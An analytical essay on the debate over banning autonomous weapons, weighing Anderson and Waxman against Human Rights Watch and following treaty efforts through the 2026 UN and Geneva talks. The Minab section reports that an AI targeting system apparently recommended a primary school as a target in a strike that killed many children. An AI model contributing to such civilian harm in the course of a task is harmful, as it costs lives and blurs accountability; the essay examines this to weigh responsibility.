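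Anderson and Waxman found it morally objectionable to withhold a weapon that could protect soldiers and civilians in order to make leaders more cautious. They argued that this would be using those people as hostages. They added that the same argument for restriction would apply to drones and high-altitude bombing, and that leaders can use too little force as well as too much, for example by failing to stop an atrocity. In their view, how much war there is depends far more on politics, diplomacy and the threats a country faces than on the available weapons.

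The hostage argument is persuasive for any single war, but it leaves out the people who would die in wars that a more cautious government would not have started. If autonomous weapons reduced civilian deaths per war by 40 per cent but the number of similar wars rose by more than about 67 per cent, total civilian deaths would still increase. Neither side had figures for either effect.

In 2016 Human Rights Watch argued that armies would lose little from a ban, because remotely operated weapons already keep soldiers out of danger. This fairly answers the charge that a ban holds soldiers hostage, but it weakens the group's earlier argument that autonomous weapons would remove a restraint on leaders. If drones already protect soldiers, replacing the drones' operators with software should not make leaders much more willing to fight.

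### Soldiers who refuse

Malinowski thought the most irreplaceable quality of human soldiers was their ability to refuse orders. In the reply that Anderson and Waxman posted, he wrote that even the worst dictators have to consider that their troops may rebel or fail to do their duty. Autonomous weapons that could hunt down protest leaders would give a dictator "an army that would never refuse an order". *Losing Humanity* had made the same point more briefly.

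Anderson and Waxman doubted that the moral code of Bashar al-Assad's commanders would decide whether he used chemical weapons in Syria. But Malinowski's argument only requires a dictator to be unsure how many of his soldiers will obey, whether or not the commanders are moral. Malinowski did not cite a case in which such doubts had stopped a massacre, and many armies have carried out massacres without rebelling, so the restraint is unreliable. Still, autonomous weapons would weaken it, because a dictator would need the loyalty of a few technicians instead of thousands of soldiers.

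This is one of Human Rights Watch's better arguments, partly because it does not depend on machines making mistakes. A weapon that always identified the right person would serve a dictator better than one that sometimes failed to. An engineer could program it to refuse unlawful orders, but the dictator's own engineers could remove the restriction. Anderson and Waxman's reliance on the responsibility of states is least convincing here, because the state is giving the orders.

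### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the attack killed at least 165 civilians, many of them children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and The New York Times (2026) reported that its site had once been part of the base.

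American forces were choosing targets with the help of Maven, a system made by Palantir. Maven, which had Anthropic's AI model Claude built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. It supports human decisions and is not an autonomous weapon. The strike therefore tests whether keeping people involved in targeting decisions ensures that someone answers for a mistake, but it cannot show how an autonomous weapon would perform.

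Accounts differ on who or what was at fault for the Iran school strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on sources who blamed people. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, years before the strike, but the note went unseen, partly because the military's computer systems were not connected.

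Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. It also reported, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, that outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan (2026) summarized these findings under a headline that names only AI as a cause, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

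Some of these accounts could be true together. If the records still listed the school as a military building, Maven could have recommended it and an officer could have approved it based on the same outdated information. Human Rights Watch had argued in 2016 that human control over individual attacks would create a link between a person and the harm. At Minab, many people may be linked to the harm, including those who kept the records and those who planned, approved and launched the strike. If they all believed that the building was military, prosecutors would face the same problem of intent as in the funeral example.

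When people plan and carry out a strike, investigators have someone to question. According to Michigan Public, a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, and the formal inquiry was to interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions and called on it to investigate the attack as a war crime.

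In May, the head of US Central Command said the inquiry was nearly over (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). By July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame. That month, members of Congress demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had not released them.

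Central Command has meanwhile tightened how it chooses targets and now uses more AI to check its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Anderson and Waxman thought this kind of correction, made across a whole armed force, would protect civilians best. But the military made the changes without officially accepting responsibility for the strike, and the families cannot learn from these changes who failed to check that the building was a school.

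## Whether to ban the weapons before they exist

Anderson and Waxman thought a treaty banning the weapons in advance would fail for practical reasons, whatever the merits of the moral case. Weapons would become autonomous too gradually for anyone to say what was prohibited, and much of the technology would have civilian uses. The most dangerous states would stay out or cheat. A ban on development would also give up benefits that nobody could yet measure.

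### Small steps

One of their examples is a small armed robot that scouts ahead of soldiers in a town. At first it looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot. In the next version the robot starts the attack and the operator can only veto it. Later still, it requests permission only if it expects civilian harm above a set level, and otherwise fires on its own. Each version is a modest change from the last, but by the end the operator has almost nothing to do.

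Anderson and Waxman expected armies to have practical reasons for each step toward autonomy. For example, an enemy can jam the radio link between a robot and its operator, so an army might build a robot that can work without the link.

Malinowski agreed that autonomy would probably advance in increments, but he thought it was still possible to find a line. In the reply that Anderson and Waxman posted, he wrote that the American military surely understood the difference between a human making life-or-death decisions and a machine making them. He was right in principle, because one could draw the line where the robot begins initiating attacks itself. But Human Rights Watch had not drawn it there, and under its definition the legality of the second version would depend on how good the supervision was.

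Inspection is a harder problem. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), Anderson, Waxman and Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli army's international law department, pointed out that a robot with a human veto and a robot without one are basically the same machine. An army that owns the first can probably reprogram it into the second, and an inspector could tell them apart only by learning how soldiers use them. Malinowski's break point doesn't solve this, because even if lawyers can define the line, inspectors may not be able to check whether an army has crossed it.

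In the war in Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a small attack drone and its pilot near the end of the flight. Ukrainian companies have therefore fitted drones with software that tracks a target the pilot has marked and steers the last few hundred metres on its own. Anderson and Waxman had foreseen both this motive for adding autonomy and how small the step would be. Because a human still picks the target, these drones are not autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition. A drone that searched for its own targets would be an autonomous weapon, though it could carry much the same camera and computer.

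Heller could not establish whether either side had let such drones attack unsupervised. That supports Anderson and Waxman's point about inspection, since a video of the explosion does not show whether a person or the drone chose the target. But the example also supports Malinowski, because the difference between the two drones is easy to state.

### Civilian technology and blinding lasers

Private companies develop much of the underlying technology for civilian uses such as cars and surgery. A treaty could not stop that work, and Anderson and Waxman thought this would make cheating easier.

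Malinowski answered with the example of blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 even though lasers have many acceptable civilian uses. They did so with a narrow rule. Anderson and colleagues note that the protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness as one of their combat functions. An army may still own a laser rangefinder that could injure someone's eyes.

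The 1995 ban on blinding lasers shows that states can ban a weapon without banning the technology inside it. It gives less support to the part of the 2012 report that had worried Anderson, the proposal to review components that might lead to autonomous weapons. The laser ban is also easier to police, because a doctor can recognise an eye injury caused by a laser, while a bullet wound looks the same whether a soldier or a program chose the victim. And it required armies to give up only one specialised weapon, whereas they want autonomy for its speed in aircraft, missile defences and much else.

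### The states that would not comply

Anderson and Waxman predicted that a ban would win wide but superficial support and do little to restrain the states most likely to build the weapons, so countries that obeyed it would face enemies that ignored it.

The *Policy Review* essay had imagined the United States facing an enemy weapon that worked well but that American lawyers considered illegal. Malinowski called this "the classic argument" for proposing a prohibitive treaty, since the United States would give up nothing it was willing to use. That is true of weapons American lawyers would reject, but a complete ban would also take away weapons they would approve, such as a machine that attacks only other machines at sea.

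When Anderson and Waxman posted his reply, they added a short retort about Syria. The United States government was then warning Bashar al-Assad not to use chemical weapons against rebels. Anderson and Waxman doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention was restraining him, because it had not stopped him from acquiring the weapons. They wrote that only a mixture of power and principle would restrain him, but allowed that the law probably helped other countries justify acting against him.

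Syria had not yet joined the convention, so the example showed how little a treaty restrains a state outside it. Later events partly supported both sides. Assad's forces used sarin near Damascus in August 2013 despite the warnings. Syria then joined the convention under threat of American strikes and surrendered the stockpile it declared, but international investigators found that its air force used sarin again in 2017. The threat of force was decisive, as Anderson and Waxman would have expected. The treaty provided the terms of the surrender and the inspectors to carry it out.

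In its 2016 paper, Human Rights Watch also argued that a ban stigmatises a weapon, which puts pressure to comply even on states that have not joined. It added that a complete ban is easier to enforce than rules that allow the weapon in some settings, because nobody has to argue about whether a particular use was permitted.

The campaigners took the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines as their model. Anderson and Waxman accepted that many people considered it a success, and that the ban on poison gas had held up well through the twentieth century. But they saw the landmine treaty as an exception. States had tried to ban submarines and military aircraft, and those bans eroded as more countries found the weapons useful.

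The landmine treaty has weakened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland have left it since 2025, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Their withdrawals suggest that stigma does not always keep a country in a ban when it fears a neighbour that does not share the stigma. All but Finland had also abstained on a UN resolution about autonomous weapons in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024).

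### Benefits nobody would know about

In the last of the four arguments, Anderson and Waxman said that autonomous weapons might one day spare civilians, and that a ban on developing them would prevent anyone from finding out whether they could. They thought supporters of a ban should accept responsibility for the risk of losing that benefit.

In 2016 Human Rights Watch appealed to the principle of precaution, under which governments should act before they have scientific certainty when a possible harm is grave. Anderson and Waxman could apply the same principle to the harm of forgoing safer weapons, so it does not settle the matter.

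The better argument for acting early is that a mistaken ban would be easier to reverse than a mistaken delay. States can amend a treaty or leave it, as the landmine withdrawals show, but an army that has built its plans around a weapon will not easily give it up. Anderson and Waxman made a similar point when they argued for involving lawyers from the start of research, because a government that has spent heavily on a design will be reluctant to abandon it on legal or ethical grounds. They concluded that legal reviews should begin early, while Human Rights Watch used this kind of reasoning to argue for an early ban.

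Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, proposed a compromise in April 2013. He asked each state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using the weapons until governments had agreed on a framework for them. On Lawfare, Anderson and Waxman praised Heyns for presenting the opposing arguments better than most supporters of a ban did. They still rejected his proposal, arguing that separating autonomous weapons from highly automated ones would be as hard under a moratorium as under a ban. They also argued that the states with the least invested would join and the most worrying ones would defect. In 2014 Anderson and colleagues added that the laws of war already provided a framework, so there was no need to wait for one.

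Their first three objections apply about as well to a moratorium as to a ban. The fourth is much weaker against a moratorium, which would delay the weapons' benefits rather than forfeit them, although a moratorium with no end date could last a long time.

### Norms instead of a treaty

Anderson and Waxman still wanted the weapons regulated. In their Hoover essay, they proposed that the United States develop standards for its own weapons, apply them through legal reviews, and explain them publicly so that other countries could adopt them. The United States could also share test results with allies and eventually refuse to export systems that did not meet the standards. Their model was the Tallinn Manual, in which legal experts convened by a NATO centre set out how existing law applies to cyber warfare.

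They also thought a treaty to regulate the weapons, rather than ban them, would be premature, because detailed rules would soon be out of date and rules general enough to last might have little substance.

A year later they were more open to one. The three-tiered process that Anderson and colleagues proposed looks like this:

| Tier | Who acts | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| International | States together | An instrument confirming that the laws of war and legal reviews apply, perhaps with technical standards such as a "kill switch" |
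| National | Each government | Its own rules for development and use, with the general policy made public |
| Practical | Arms makers and armed forces | Design guidance, tests, operating procedures and rules of engagement |

They wrote that some international instrument was "probably needed eventually" and could even be a new protocol to the CCW. It would mostly record practices that states had already converged on.

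Malinowski had pointed out the weakness of this approach in 2012. In the reply Anderson and Waxman posted, he wrote that he admired the professors' idealism but doubted that Russian and Chinese generals would trade notes with NATO on how to program the rule of distinction. Human Rights Watch added in 2016 that states keep their weapons reviews largely secret. Anderson and Waxman had recognised the problem and suggested that governments publish their review procedures even when they could not publish the results. Outsiders could then judge whether a government's review process was serious, but they still could not tell how rigorously it had tested a particular weapon.

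The United States later tried something close to the plan Anderson and Waxman had proposed. In February 2023 it published a political declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy, which calls for legal reviews, testing and senior oversight but is not legally binding. More than fifty states, including many of America's partners, had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China, the two countries Malinowski had named, had not. A norms-based approach thus has the same gap in membership that Anderson and Waxman expected of a treaty.

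### Later positions

In 2016 Anderson, writing alone, asked why states were in such a hurry to regulate autonomous weapons but not cyber-weapons. The question was reasonable, because the Stuxnet computer worm had already damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, while fully autonomous weapons were still largely hypothetical. But the inconsistency could equally be a reason to regulate both.

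His 2017 chapter with Waxman in an Oxford handbook on law and technology set out the arguments on each side for readers new to the subject. They again concluded that a categorical ban was unjustified and that lawyers should evaluate each weapon under existing law. By then neither they nor Human Rights Watch had changed position on a ban, and little direct argument between them remained.

Human Rights Watch later changed its proposal, and by 2025 it was asking for a two-part treaty instead of a single ban. The first part would prohibit systems that inherently operate without meaningful human control, and systems that target people. The second would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that they always remain under meaningful human control.

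The new proposal addresses some of the early criticism. A missile defence system no longer needs an exception, since it could fall under the regulations, so Wittes's complaint about Iron Dome mostly no longer applies. The proposal also resembles the top tier of the 2014 plan, because both use international rules to govern weapons that remain legal.

Two disagreements remain. Anderson and colleagues rejected meaningful human control as a first principle because they still thought performance mattered more than whether the attacker was human. They also asked how a rule about lethal decisions would apply to a weapon that attacks a tank with soldiers inside. Negotiators would have to answer the same question in the text of a ban on systems that target people.

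### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly first took up the subject in 2023. Its disarmament committee passed a resolution that November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (*164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2023). The resolution stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns the weapons raise but did not commit states to a ban.

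Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution, and 15 states abstained, including China, India, Iran, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. The United States neither voted against it nor abstained. Human Rights Watch noted that many of the states that did were investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons.

The 2025 resolution went further by calling on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In October 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported similar support for a further resolution.

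These large majorities overstate support for a treaty. When states met in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 backed adopting legally binding rules soon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

### The talks in Geneva

In 2013 Anderson and Waxman called agreement on what counts as a prohibited autonomous weapon "unattainable". States have discussed the weapons since 2014 under the CCW, where they decide by consensus. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text only partly counts against Anderson and Waxman's pessimism, because states can define a category of weapons without agreeing to prohibit any of them.

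The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Delegates met informally for the rest of the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a majority at first supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts.

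At about two in the morning, the text still included an instruction for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. States are to work on the instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, but they have not settled whether it will be binding.

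Anderson and Waxman had worried that some states would refuse to sign a ban, or would sign it and break it. In Geneva, those states could more easily stop the treaty from being written, because the talks required consensus. But the United States, which Anderson and Waxman had counted on to lead the world towards responsible standards, also resisted binding rules. Its domestic policy has been more consistent. When the Pentagon rewrote its directive in January 2023, it kept the senior review and added no prohibition.

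Observers disagree about whether the CCW can still produce rules after this result. The Jerusalem Post quoted a diplomat who attended as saying that a protocol "remains a possibility". Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would now have to pursue them elsewhere. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, was more cautious, saying that supporters may start a separate process if the next two years produce nothing (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). He had in mind the Oslo Process, through which willing states banned cluster munitions in 2008 without the CCW.

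Campaigners have precedents for seeking a ban inside or outside the CCW. States adopted the blinding-laser ban within it, by consensus. They negotiated the landmine ban outside it after talks there had failed to produce one, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the CCW, but they probably would not sign it either. The treaty would then depend on the stigma that Human Rights Watch expects a ban to create.
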